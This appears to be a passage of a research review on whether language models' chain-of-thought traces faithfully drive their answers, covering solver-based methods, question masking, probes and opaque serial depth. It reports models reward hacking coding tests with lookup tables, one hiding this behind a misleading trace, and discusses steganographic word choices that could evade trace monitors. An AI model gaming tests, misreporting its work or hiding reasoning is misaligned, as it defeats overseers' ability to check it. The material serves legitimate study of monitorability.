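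The model is first trained to imitate example graphs, which for the arithmetic tasks came from GPT-4o. Reinforcement learning then has it write 16 candidate graphs for each problem and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. On arithmetic tasks, a graph earns 2 points for a valid format, up to 3 for an answer at or near the correct one, and 1 for each value it shares with a reference graph.

The table gives average accuracy for four small models, with 2 to 4 billion parameters.

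| Benchmark | Graphs, both stages | Graphs, imitation only | Free text, imitation | Free text, reinforcement learning | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k+ (altered word problems) | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| iGSM (computer-generated problems) | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.26 |

Graphs also scored highest on two benchmarks of logical proofs. They did badly on MATH. Senatorov and colleagues attribute this partly to the models having memorised some of its problems. Another likely reason is that many competition problems need algebra or a case-by-case argument, which is hard to write as a chain of arithmetic operations.

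The last column shows how models scored when trained to give only an answer, which helps show where a model could have known the answer before writing its graph. These models scored zero on GSM8k+, so when a graph leads to the right answer there, it is unlikely that the model already had the answer and encoded it in the graph. They scored 0.44 on iGSM, so a model could often have done this on those problems.

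To test whether the models themselves use their graphs, Senatorov and colleagues had them write an answer after the graph and rewarded answers that matched it. They then edited the graphs, as in *Breaking the Chain*. Averaged over the four models, the written answer matched the graph both before and after the edit in 48.2% of cases on iGSM and 40.2% on MATH. Reinforcement learning had raised both figures, with the one for MATH rising from 21.4%. They conclude that the trained models tend to derive their answers from the graph. But both scores are below 50%, so it is still much safer to let software compute the answer.

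The score was zero on GSM8k+, a benchmark that redefines the arithmetic symbols in each problem so that memorised answers are wrong. For example, a + b might mean a + b − 2, so the parking lot would hold 3 cars. Qwen3-4B's graphs gave the correct new answer in 44.3% of cases, but its written answers did so in only 0.2%. The written answers matched the original benchmark's answers in 42.0% of cases, which Senatorov and colleagues interpret as recall from memory. However, a model that used its graph but added in the ordinary way would also give the original answer, 5. This would explain why 42.0% is so close to 44.3%. Researchers could separate the two explanations by editing the graph and checking whether the written answer changes to the edited graph's result under ordinary arithmetic.

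### Running the explanation without the question

*TRUE* (Yang, 2026) tests whether an explanation contains the whole procedure. The explanation must list operations on named quantities without stating intermediate values or the final answer. A separate "blind" executor receives these steps without the question and tries to reach the answer. The executor uses GPT-4o-mini to interpret the steps, along with calculators and other rule-based tools.

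Yang reports how often the executor recovered answers the original model had got right. When GPT-4o-mini was also the original model, the average over four prompting methods, with 200 questions per benchmark, was 98.1% on GSM8K, 95.4% on MATH and 68.2% on BBH, a collection of varied reasoning tasks. It was only 38.5% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

On BBH, the prompting method had little effect on accuracy but a large effect on how often the executor could recover right answers from the reasoning. Ordinary chain of thought was 71.5% accurate, and Plan-and-Solve, which asks for a plan first, was 70.0% accurate. The executor failed to recover 4.2% of the right answers with ordinary chain of thought and 54.3% with Plan-and-Solve.

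These failures show only that the written steps weren't enough for the executor, though Yang treats them as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. The model may have reasoned as it wrote and left out a fact that seemed obvious. Success doesn't prove faithfulness either, because a model can settle on an answer first and then write out a complete method for reaching it. The executor may also fill gaps in the steps with GPT-4o-mini's own knowledge, and Yang acknowledges that the test's reliability is limited by that of the model it uses.

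### Explaining the steps that ran

*Moxia* (Bruno, 2026) describes a system for solving math problems that gives the language model much less to write. Software matches each question against 5,741 known types of problem, each with its own solver and, where a model is needed, its own prompt. The model, Qwen 2.5 7B, only copies the relevant details into a fixed form, and about three-quarters of the types don't need it at all.

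Bruno's example asks how many ways seven people can sit at a round table if no two of three particular people are adjacent. The model writes the name of the problem type, n = 7 and k = 3. The solver then does the following:

1. It seats the four other people around the table, which can happen in 3! = 6 ways and leaves four gaps.
2. It puts the three people into different gaps, in 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 ways.
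3. It multiplies 6 by 24 to get 144.

The solver records these steps as it works, and separate software turns the record into prose. That software has no access to the question or to a language model, so it can't add a plausible step that the solver didn't record. The record can still be wrong if the code that writes it has errors. Moxia also uses the same data to produce theorems for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Bruno found two theorems that were false even though the answers beside them were correct, and fixed them before release.

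Moxia answered 95.6% of the 5,000 MATH test problems correctly, got none wrong and declined to answer the other 220. Bruno designed the problem types while looking at the test problems, so these figures measure how much of the benchmark the types cover, not how well Moxia handles new kinds of problem. On GSM8K, it answered 1,100 of 1,319 problems and got 84.5% of those right. On a harder version of GSM8K, 68.4% of its answers were right. Bruno writes that when the model turns a word problem into a plausible but wrong set of equations, the problem is solved faithfully but the answer is wrong.

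### Catching a program that prints a constant

Each of the 2026 systems has some protection against a program like `answer = 5`. When Senatorov and colleagues collected graphs from GPT-4o for training, they required the last node to be an operation. This rule excludes a lone 5 but would allow 5 + 0. During reinforcement learning, graphs also earn points for matching a reference graph, which favours a real derivation. If the reference adds 3 and 2, three possible graphs would score as follows.

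| Graph | Valid format | Correct answer | Values shared with the reference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 5 + 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 |

The training compares candidates for the same problem, so it would favour 3 + 2 over a lone 5 whenever the model wrote both. But if all 16 candidates were a lone 5, none would be at a disadvantage. In a test on Qwen3-4B, removing the points for shared values hardly changed accuracy on GSM8k+ (43.9% with them and 44.0% without). The test measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether constant graphs became more common.

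Moxia's developer checks the solvers before they go into use. One check rejects any solver that returns a fixed value. Another changes the quantities in a problem and requires the answer to change accordingly. If the parking lot starts with 30 cars, a real solver returns 32, while `answer = 5` still returns 5. The program has to stay the same during this test, because a model that received the new question could write a new program containing only `answer = 32`.

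The forms that Moxia's model fills in also leave little room for a hidden answer. The form for the seating problem has no field where the model could write 144. The general forms for word problems leave more room because the model writes its own equations. For these forms, Moxia relies on instructing the model not to calculate the final answer.

If enforced, TRUE's ban on intermediate values and final answers would also exclude the constant program. But Yang took the explanations from standard prompting methods, whose traces normally contain such values, so it is unclear how strictly the ban was enforced.

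No safeguard of this kind can detect a model that first works out 5 and then writes 3 + 2, because a model that needed the program to get 5 would write the same one.

### Problems that don't fit a program

Formal translation works best when the question contains everything needed to answer it. On StrategyQA, Lyu and colleagues' method scored 63.0%, compared with 72.5% for chain of thought, partly because Codex made many errors in Datalog, the logic language it had to use. Many of the questions are also hard because they require outside knowledge. To decide whether a pear would sink in water, for example, the program compares two densities, which the model has to supply from memory. The program shows which densities it used but not where they came from.

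Translation can also lose information. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists this among the weaknesses of solver-based methods, along with small translation errors that ruin the result. It describes a remedy called LINC, which translates the question several times, solves each version and takes the most common answer. This should help with random errors, but not with a misreading that most of the translations share.

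In some systems, the model makes separate judgements and a program combines them. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to diagnose computer outages. A model labels each component as healthy, a symptom or an origin of the fault, and a program computes which origins explain the alerts.

*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to disputed claims. One example is whether it is a good idea to drink milk when you have a cough. This question doesn't break down into a calculation, but a model can write arguments for and against drinking milk and score each one from 0 to 1. A fixed formula then combines the scores.

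Let v be the claim's starting score, s the strength of the supporting arguments and a the strength of the attacking ones. The claim's final score is:

- v + (1 − v)(s − a) if the supporting side is stronger
- v − v(a − s) if the attacking side is stronger
- v if they are equally strong

The strengths of arguments on the same side are combined as 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)…, where each x is the strength of one argument. The system accepts a claim if the claim's final score is above 0.5.

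Suppose a claim starts at 0.5, with one supporting argument at 0.6 and one attacking argument at 0.9. Its final score is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.35, so the system rejects it. If a user finds the attack unconvincing and lowers its score to 0.5, the claim's final score becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, and the system accepts it. Freedman and colleagues prove that raising the score of an argument in the claim's favour can never lower the claim's final score. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents an interactive version in which users can change scores and add their own arguments.

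Freedman and colleagues call these decisions faithfully explained because the scores and the formula determine them. But nothing explains why the model gave an argument 0.9 instead of 0.5. The claim's starting score can also make the decision depend partly on the model's direct opinion of the claim. In their opening example, about whether Spain once banned Kepler's works, the supporting argument scores 0.85, the attacking argument scores 0.70, and the claim ends up at 0.75. The formula gives that result only if the claim started at about 0.71. From a neutral 0.5, it would have reached only 0.575.

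The starting score also seems to account for much of the accuracy. On 500 medical claims, GPT-4o's accuracy was 0.83 when it set the starting score itself and wrote one argument for each side, but 0.74 when the starting score was a neutral 0.5. Asking the model how confident it was in the claim gave 0.82, and chain of thought gave 0.85. The model can still go directly from question to answer through the starting score, but users can see and change that score.

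### Does this only move the opaque part?

Critics can say that these systems only move the unexplained computation from the answer to the translation. Pan and colleagues accept that the burden moves, but argue that representing a problem is easier than solving it. A problem that takes five steps of deduction needn't be much harder to write down than one that takes a single step. Their results support this, since the solver's advantage over chain of thought grew from 7.1% on problems that needed no deduction to 39.4% on those that needed up to five steps. The models they tested date from 2023 or earlier, and current models need a solver less for such problems.

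A better defence for current models is that people can check a program without knowing how the model wrote it. A valid proof stays valid even if its author guessed the theorem first. In the seating problem, a user only has to confirm that the problem type, the 7 and the 3 match the question, since the solver does the rest. Bruno adds that people can trace each mistake to a particular part of the system. One solver gave the probability of rolling more than 4 on a die as 0 instead of 1/3 because it had no rule for "greater than" and used a default count of zero. Bruno changed the code to decline such cases.

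This defence works when checking the translation is easier than solving the problem. It works well for the parking lot problem, less well for a long legal puzzle in first-order logic, and hardly at all for an argument's score of 0.9, because a user can dispute the score but can't check it against the question. It also doesn't help someone who wants to know what influenced the model, for example whether an essay's length affected the rubric marks the model gave it.

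## Can a model be made to answer only from what it wrote?

A Python interpreter doesn't receive the question, so its output depends only on the program. Many questions can't be answered by running a program, though, and a language model has to answer those itself. Several groups have tried to restrict the model in the same way. It reads the question and writes a trace in ordinary prose, then has to answer from the trace alone.

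### How the question reaches the answer

A language model looks back through attention. At each layer, the network compares the current position i with every earlier position j and computes a relevance score zᵢⱼ. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, then combines information from the earlier positions in those proportions:

weight on j = exp(zᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zᵢₖ)

Suppose only three earlier tokens matter when the model writes its answer. One is from the question and scores 2, and two are from the trace and score 1 and 0. The attention weights are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the answer draws mostly on the question, whatever the trace contains.

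We can close this route either by deleting the question and running the model again on the trace alone, or by using an attention mask. The mask leaves the question in the input but sets the question's attention scores to minus infinity whenever the model computes an answer token. Since exp(−∞) = 0, the question token gets no weight, and the two trace tokens get 0.73 and 0.27.

An earlier method, FRODO, still let the model answer directly from the question but trained it to do so less. Paul, West and colleagues (2024) found in *Making Reasoning Matter* that GPT-4 changed its answer only 30% of the time when they gave it a trace that pointed to a different one. FRODO uses two small models, one that writes the trace and one that reads both the question and the trace and then answers. The answering model is trained on both right and wrong traces and has to give whichever answer the trace supports,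 so it can't succeed by learning a fixed answer to each question. Compared with ordinary training, FRODO modestly increased the effect of a changed trace on the answer, from 32.2 to 39.9 points on StrategyQA and from 29.2 to 31.2 on QuaRel, another set of reasoning questions.

### Deleting the question

Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, delete it. An ordinary model produces its trace and answer according to

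p(T, A | Q) = p(T | Q) · p(A | Q, T)

and theirs according to

p(T, A | Q) = p(T | Q) · p(A | T).

The name refers to the same Markov property that Foutter and colleagues wanted from a driving model. The last factor does not include the question, so completeness holds by construction.

An untrained model does badly under this rule because it writes traces for a reader who can also see the question. Training therefore rewards traces that make the correct answer A* likely on their own:

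reward = ln p(A* | T) − ln p₀(A* | T₀)

Here p₀ is a frozen copy of the original model and T₀ is the trace that this copy writes. If the new trace gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8 and the frozen copy's trace gives it 0.2, the reward is ln 4, or about 1.39. The training loop has four steps:

1. The model writes several different traces for the same question, and the frozen copy writes one.
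2. With the question gone, the model computes the log-probability of the correct answer from each of its traces. The frozen copy does the same from its own.
3. The software subtracts the frozen copy's result from each of the others, then rescales the rewards within the group to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
4. An update makes the better traces more likely and also trains the network to get the correct answer from them. A penalty discourages traces that the frozen copy would have been unlikely to write.

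Every trace in a group has the same baseline, so the rescaling in step 3 cancels it. In practice, the model learns from the differences between its own traces.

The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. The last column shows a version trained the same way but with access to the question when it answered.

| Task | Trace limit (tokens) | Before training | Question deleted | Question visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
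| GSM8K (word problems) | 100 | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 50 | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 150 | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% |
| SVAMP (short word problems) | 50 | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% |
| Adding fifteen numbers | 150 | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |

Only the gaps on GSM8K and MMLU are larger than the statistical uncertainty. Deleting the question lowered the score by 6 points on one of these tasks, 13 on the other and about zero on the remaining three. The method doesn't work equally well for every model. Qwen3 4B's score rose from 13.0% to 71.6% on GSM8K but only from 0.0% to 0.5% on the addition task.

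Much of the improvement over the untrained model probably comes from learning to be brief. In one GSM8K problem, the largest frog weighs 120 pounds, ten times as much as the smallest, and the task is to find the difference. The untrained model had only reached 10x = 120 when it hit the limit. The trained model divided 120 by 10, subtracted the resulting 12 from 120 and wrote that the difference was 108 pounds, so answering from its trace only requires copying the 108.

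Viteri and colleagues then damaged the traces by deleting tokens, replacing characters or digits, or cutting off the beginning or end. The model without the question lost more accuracy than the model with it on four of the five tasks: 25.0 points more on ARC-Challenge, 11.2 on SVAMP, 5.3 on GSM8K and 4.4 on MMLU. On the addition task it lost 1.5 points less. They also had models read 200 tokens of a Wikipedia article, write a 50-token trace and predict the next 100 tokens. Damage again hurt predictions more for the model that had only its trace, and the gap grew as the damage increased.

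They take this as evidence that the answer depends on the trace. But the result is nearly inevitable, because one model can still use the question when its trace is damaged, while the other has only the trace to read. The test confirms that the second model can't read the question, but it is weaker evidence that the steps in the trace led to its conclusion.

### Changing what the model learns from

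Jia and colleagues let the model see the question when it answered, but changed the training to make it less likely to learn the shortcut. To measure the effect, they created numerical measures of sufficiency, completeness and necessity that don't require a new test for each task.

For sufficiency, a separate reference model reads the trace, and its uncertainty about the answer is the score. Completeness and necessity each have two measures. The first kind uses masks. Let D(p₁ ‖ p₂) be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Then

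- direct effect = D(p(A | Q, T) ‖ p(A | T)), the change when the answer can't attend to the question
- necessity = D(p(A | Q, T) ‖ p(A | Q)), the change when it can't attend to the trace.

The second kind uses gradients. For each token, the researchers calculate how strongly a tiny change in its input vector would affect the model's loss on the answer. They add up these sensitivities over the question, the trace and the answer. The question's share of the total measures the shortcut, and the trace's share measures necessity. One weakness is that a longer trace may get a larger share just because it has more tokens.

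To check the measures, Jia and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, which had acknowledged far fewer of the hints that changed its answers. The entropy and gradient measures correctly ranked Qwen as more faithful. The masked measure of necessity ranked the models in the wrong order, much like the step-removal metric that Angdembay and colleagues tested. Once training had made a model nearly certain of its answers, the masked measure of direct effect varied with the little uncertainty that remained, so Jia and colleagues rely mainly on the gradients. Ranking two models correctly is still thin support for a measure, because one with no value has an even chance of doing so.

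They tested four changes to reinforcement learning. Each changes only how the weights are updated, and the model still writes its traces and earns its rewards as usual.

- **Update mask:** answer tokens can't attend to the question while the software computes the update.
- **Gradient mask:** answer tokens can attend to the question, but the update doesn't strengthen those connections.
- **CoT Gradient:** only the computation at trace positions contributes to the change in the weights.
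- **FACT:** the software shifts the question's hidden states in the direction that hurts the model most, then trains it on the result, which makes features of the question less dependable as a shortcut.

In the first experiment, Gemma 3 1B solved arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary training, accuracy levelled off near 75%, as expected if the model had learned to repeat the guess, and the traces seldom contained the guess. All four changes made it appear in the trace much more often. That count is inflated, because a trace that solves the problem properly will contain the value of a correct guess anyway. A better test was to alter the guess in either the question or the trace and compare how far the answer moved. As ordinary training went on, the answer depended increasingly on the copy in the question. With the two masks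 and CoT Gradient, the answer depended on the copy in the trace about as much as on the copy in the question, or more. CoT Gradient also gave much better accuracy when the guess was wrong.

In the second experiment, Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters had to repair faulty programs and earned a reward for passing a set of visible tests. They soon learned to cheat by writing a lookup table that lists the expected output for each visible test, without fixing the program. With every training method, the 4B models eventually passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. The trace almost never contained the lookup table after ordinary training or the gradient mask, but it often did with the other three changes, most consistently with CoT Gradient.

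A monitor that scans traces for lookup tables would catch these cases, but the model doesn't explicitly admit to cheating in its traces. In one published example, the prompt forbade lookup tables. The model trained with FACT described ordinary bugs in its trace, announced a corrected version of the program and then wrote out a lookup table.

The third experiment tested whether the benefit carries over to a shortcut that never appeared in training. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems without hints, then added wrong hints to 1,000 new problems. CoT Gradient didn't reduce accuracy on problems without hints, and it didn't make the model better at resisting wrong hints. But when the model followed a hint, it acknowledged this in its trace at a rate that stayed stable during training, while the rate fell under ordinary training. The team could not try the two masks in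 this experiment because both are incompatible with the fast software that normally computes attention, and their memory use grows with the square of the text's length.

None of these methods guarantees that a model will answer only from what it wrote. The finished model can still read the question as it answers, and the evidence shows only that it tends to do so less, or more openly.

### Keeping the mask on when the model answers

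Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, combine training with a mask that stays in place during use. They train the model on four kinds of example:

| Question | Trace | Answer to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Original |
| Original | Argues for a different answer | The different answer |
| Original plus a misleading hint | Original | Original |
| Removed | Original | Original |

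In the last three rows, only the answer counts towards the training loss, because otherwise the model would also learn to write the misleading traces. In use, the model writes its trace normally, and the mask then stops the answer tokens from attending to the question. On multiple-choice tasks, the options stay visible because the model needs them to turn its conclusion into a letter.

Wang and colleagues tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on four question sets. They combined four tests of faithfulness into one score. CASE scored highest for every model on every question set, on average 37% above the best alternative. Its average accuracy was 74.88%, compared with 74.80% for the best alternatives. Training can be unreliable when the model can still answer directly from the question. On ARC-Challenge, FRODO, one of the alternatives, reduced the share of Llama-3.1-8B's answers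 that changed with the question from 32.4% to 8.6%, but raised it from 38.2% to 46.6% for Qwen3-8B.

An experiment on ARC-Easy with Llama-3.1-8B separates the effects of the training and the mask. The last three columns show how often the answer changed when the researchers replaced the trace with dots, replaced it with an argument for a different answer, or kept the trace and replaced the question.

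| Version | Accuracy | Dots | Different argument | Different question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.2% | 4.2% | 96.2% | 35.8% |
| Training only | 94.6% | 7.8% | 99.4% | 23.0% |
| Mask only | 93.4% | 61.0% | 96.8% | 1.8% |
| Training and mask | 94.4% | 63.6% | 97.6% | 0.2% |
| Training, then the text alone | 93.8% | 37.4% | 99.4% | 20.2% |

The original model already followed a trace that argued for another answer, but when the trace was only dots, it nearly always gave the same answer as before. It can evidently answer from either the trace or the question, and uses whichever offers an answer. Most of the change in the second and fourth columns comes from the mask rather than the training. As with the Markovian model, a high score in the "dots" column is almost automatic once the question is hidden, because blind guessing among four options would change about 75% of the answers.

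In the version in the last row, the trained model answers from the text of the trace without the question, as in Viteri and colleagues' method. Puzzlingly, changing the question still changed a fifth of its answers. They should change only through the randomness of sampling, unless something in the model's input still reflected the question. Wang and colleagues conclude that masking works better than deleting the question. This result makes that hard to accept as a finding about faithfulness, though masking was also slightly more accurate.

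### What a mask leaves behind

Deleting the question has a different effect from masking it. Suppose a model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm, and its whole trace is "The third side is 13." If the software deletes the question and feeds this sentence back in, the network computes new hidden states from the sentence alone. The 5 and the 12 are no longer in the input, so the model can't work out that the perimeter is 30 cm.

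With a mask, the software keeps the hidden states that the network computed while writing the sentence. The network could still attend to the question then, so the state at "13" may also contain the 5 and the 12. Although the mask blocks the answer token from attending to the question, the token can still attend to that state and may get from it all three sides to add up, while a person reading the trace sees only the number 13.

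The two designs therefore offer different guarantees. If H is the set of hidden states at the trace positions, deletion ensures that I(Q; A | T) = 0, while masking ensures only that I(Q; A | H) = 0. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this difference. They count anything that passes through H as part of the reasoning, and edit the visible text to check whether the words matter too. That is a reasonable definition of where the computation happens, but it doesn't ensure that the question affects the answer only through the visible text, which is what a reader of the trace would want. The masked measure of direct effect that Jia and colleagues use also misses any influence that passes through H but not through the text.

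Hidden states can carry a lot of information in practice. In *MEMENTO*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models to save memory by pausing during long reasoning, summarising the latest block of text and continuing with that block masked. They then compared two ways of continuing from the same summaries. When Qwen3-8B kept the hidden states computed while the full block was visible, it solved 66.1% of the problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. When the software recomputed those states from only the question and the summaries, it solved 50.8%.

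Some of that drop may instead have occurred because the model was trained only with the original states, not the recomputed ones. But Kontonis and colleagues also recovered information from the states that was missing from the text of the summaries. This information came from earlier reasoning rather than the question, but it leaked through the same mechanism.

One of Wang and colleagues' results suggests that information from the question also gets past the mask. StrategyQA answers are true or false, and without the statement a model may not have enough information to tell what it is judging, so CASE normally masks only 80% of the question on that dataset. When the researchers masked the whole question, Llama-3.1-8B answered 71.4% of the questions correctly. When they then kept each trace but replaced the fully masked question, 65.0% of the answers changed.

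They explain that the model is less able to keep to the right verdict with so little of the question in view. The randomness this would add can't account for a figure this high. If the words of the trace alone set the odds of each answer, those odds would be the same after the swap. A model that is right 71.4% of the time would repeat its answer in at least 0.714² = 51% of cases, and so change it in at most 49%. Unless the two runs differed in some other way, the new question must have affected the answer through the hidden states at the trace positions.

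Deletion is thus the stronger design for anyone who wants to rely on the text, but it is harder to train because the model has to learn to write down everything it will need.

### An answer chosen before the reasoning

Even deletion controls only how the model gets from the trace to the answer. The model reads the question while it writes the trace, so it could still choose an answer first and justify it afterwards, as with the one-line program `answer = 5`.

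Viteri and colleagues accept that they can't exclude this and don't claim full faithfulness, but they argue that it is unlikely on hard problems. The network performs a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it can't finish a long calculation while reading the question and has to use the trace. This argument is convincing for a sum of fifteen numbers. For the Wikipedia task, they argue instead that the trace is too short to hold the text the model has to predict. That argument fails for ordinary questions, whose answers fit easily into a trace.

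The argument from difficulty is weak for ARC-Challenge, where the Markovian model did best against the comparison model. Wang and colleagues' dots test changed only 13.6% of the original Llama-3.1-8B's answers there, so this model can usually answer such questions without written reasoning. The damage tests suggest that the trained model may do so as well. Cutting text from the beginning of its traces lowered its score by 43.9 points more than it lowered the score of the model that could see the question, but cutting from the end lowered it by only 6.9 points more. The words that determined the answer seem to have come early, as they would if the model stated its choice first and then justified it. On GSM8K, where the model has to calculate, the end of the trace mattered more.

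Researchers can look for early answers with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the final answer from the model's hidden states. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes one for yes-or-no questions. The probe is built by averaging the hidden states just before the reasoning starts, separately for questions the model goes on to answer "yes" and "no", and subtracting one average from the other. If the alignment between this difference and the hidden states for new questions predicts the model's answers, information about the answer was present before the model wrote anything.

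The evidence so far is mixed. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could predict whether a reasoning model would call an external tool, in some cases before it had produced any reasoning tokens. Pushing the hidden states towards the opposite decision changed the model's behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the benchmark, and the model often justified the new decision in its trace instead of resisting it.

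*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) found no such signal on puzzles the model had to work through. Its probe scored 0.178 at the end of the prompt, where chance was 0.180. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied models that can decline to act. For the first three-quarters of the reasoning, the decision was hardly more predictable from the hidden states than from the text alone (AUROC 0.64 to 0.68, against 0.631). It became almost fully predictable (0.976) only at the end. Such a late signal is ambiguous, because by then the hidden states may just reflect the conclusion the model has written.

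These results fit the argument from difficulty. If that argument is right, a bottleneck gives the least assurance on easy questions, which are also where it reduces the model's performance least.

### Words with a private meaning

The text could also mean something different to the model than to its readers. A model might learn to hide information in its choice of words, which is called steganography. For example, it could begin its reasoning with "therefore" when the answer is yes and "so" when the answer is no, regardless of what it wrote after that.

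Viteri and colleagues give two reasons why training should not produce such codes. The penalty in step 4 discourages text to which the original model assigns low probability, and gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, should reach plain language sooner than an elaborate code. As evidence, they gave Llama's traces for GSM8K to Mistral, Phi-3.5 Mini and GPT-2, a much older and smaller model that they consider incapable of decoding anything sophisticated. As training made the traces more useful to Llama, they also became more useful to the other three models.

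This is good evidence that the traces contain the answer in a form other models can read. The frog trace, for example, states the 108. But a trace that helps every reader can still carry extra information that only the model that wrote it can use. The penalty is also a weak defence against short codes. Choosing between "therefore" and "so" hardly changes how probable a text is, and two such choices can identify one of four options.

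Paraphrasing the traces would be a more direct test. If the model's answers stay the same, the model is probably using the meaning of the traces rather than their exact wording. Viteri and colleagues did not report such a test, and they leave the study of how people interpret the traces to future work.

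## How much reasoning can happen between written steps?

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that hard problems force a model to reason in its trace, and that this is a reason to expect people can learn something from reading traces. Whether the argument holds for a given model depends on how long a calculation its network can complete between one token and the next.

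### Why long calculations pass through the text

Most current language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer takes as input the output of the layer below, at its own token position and, through attention, at earlier positions. Information can move up through the layers and forward to later tokens, but never down to a lower layer. A result from the top layer can reach the bottom layer only if the model writes it as a token and reads that token in the next forward pass.

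Suppose a prompt describes a row of boxes, each containing the number of the next box to open, and asks where a player ends up after opening twelve. The model has three layers, and each layer can look up the contents of one box. If the model follows the numbers one at a time, it gets through three boxes in a forward pass. It can then write down the number of the next box and continue from there, finishing in four passes. Writing dots wouldn't help in the same way, because a dot doesn't record which box comes next, and each layer can still use only what the layers below it have computed.

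Real models have dozens of layers, and each layer can do more than look inside a box. But an ordinary transformer uses the same number of layers for every question, however hard it is.

### Measuring the longest hidden chain

Counting layers is a crude way to compare networks, since designers disagree about what counts as a layer. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, use a measure from complexity theory instead. They treat the network as a circuit of simple operations. Each operation either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to a single number. The depth of a circuit is the length of its longest path from input to output. The depth of a network that computes the function f is then

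Depth(f) = min over circuits C of (max over paths P in C of the length of P)

where C ranges over the circuits that compute f and whose size is at most polynomial in the network's number of parameters. Without the size limit, a giant table listing the answer to every possible input would count as a shallow circuit.

Next, they mark the points in the computation that a person can read, such as the input and output tokens. For each readable point u, let fᵤ be the function that computes u from the readable points before it. The opaque serial depth is the largest value of Depth(fᵤ), which is the length of the longest possible chain of computation between readable points.

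Finding the shallowest circuit is too hard in practice, but any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound. The algorithm works backwards:

1. Start at a readable point and follow its inputs back through the network.
2. At each operation, take the largest depth among its inputs and add the operation's own depth. An operation on one or two numbers adds 1. A sum of n numbers adds ⌈log₂ n⌉, because the circuit can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on.
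3. Stop following a path when it reaches another readable point.
4. Repeat this for every readable point and keep the largest total.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each hidden neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

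| Layer | Multiplying | Adding | ReLU | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. This total grows slowly with width. With 1,024 neurons in each hidden layer instead of four, each sum would take 10 rounds instead of 2, and the total would be 25.

They did the same calculation by hand for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. N is the number of tokens, and the last column gives the bound for the longest text each model accepts.

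| Model | Formula | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ N | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ N | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ N | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ N | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth, and doubling the length of the text adds at most 20 to the depth. Depth here counts single additions and multiplications, so a depth of 11,662 corresponds to far fewer than 11,662 steps of reasoning.

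Brown-Cohen and colleagues also released a program that computes a bound on a model's depth from its code in seconds. Its results for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher than the hand calculations because it misses some simplifications. They used it on a mixture-of-experts model, which runs only part of its network for each token, and got a bound of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. They conclude that this design probably lowers depth. But the two models also differ in the number and width of their layers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the experts.

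### Architectures with longer hidden chains

The same method shows how depth grows in other designs. Let L be the number of layers, D the number of values in a hidden state and R the number of reasoning steps a model carries out in hidden states. The example figures assume L = 50, D = 4,096, N = 131,072 and R = 1,000. The formulas leave out constant factors, so these figures are useful only for comparison.

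| Architecture | Depth grows with | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | L(log N + log D) | 1,450 |
| Recurrent network | (L + N) log D | 1.6 million |
| Continuous latent reasoning | L · R(log N + log D) | 1.45 million |
| Persistent opaque memory | No bound in terms of L, N and D | – |

A recurrent network passes a hidden state from each token to the next, so a chain of computation can run through the whole text without passing through a written word. In continuous latent reasoning, the model feeds its final hidden state back in as the next input instead of choosing a token, and each step adds the depth of a full forward pass. With persistent opaque memory, a model stores hidden states and can keep building on them in later sessions, so the chain may grow for as long as people use the system. A memory that stores readable text doesn't add to the depth of this unwritten computation.

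The figure for recurrent networks overstates the depth of some popular designs. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that published its own version of the measure in September 2026, points out that the recurrent design Mamba has a mathematically equivalent form that processes tokens in parallel. Mamba's depth is therefore only moderately higher than a transformer's, even when it runs one token at a time.

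### What a low depth doesn't rule out

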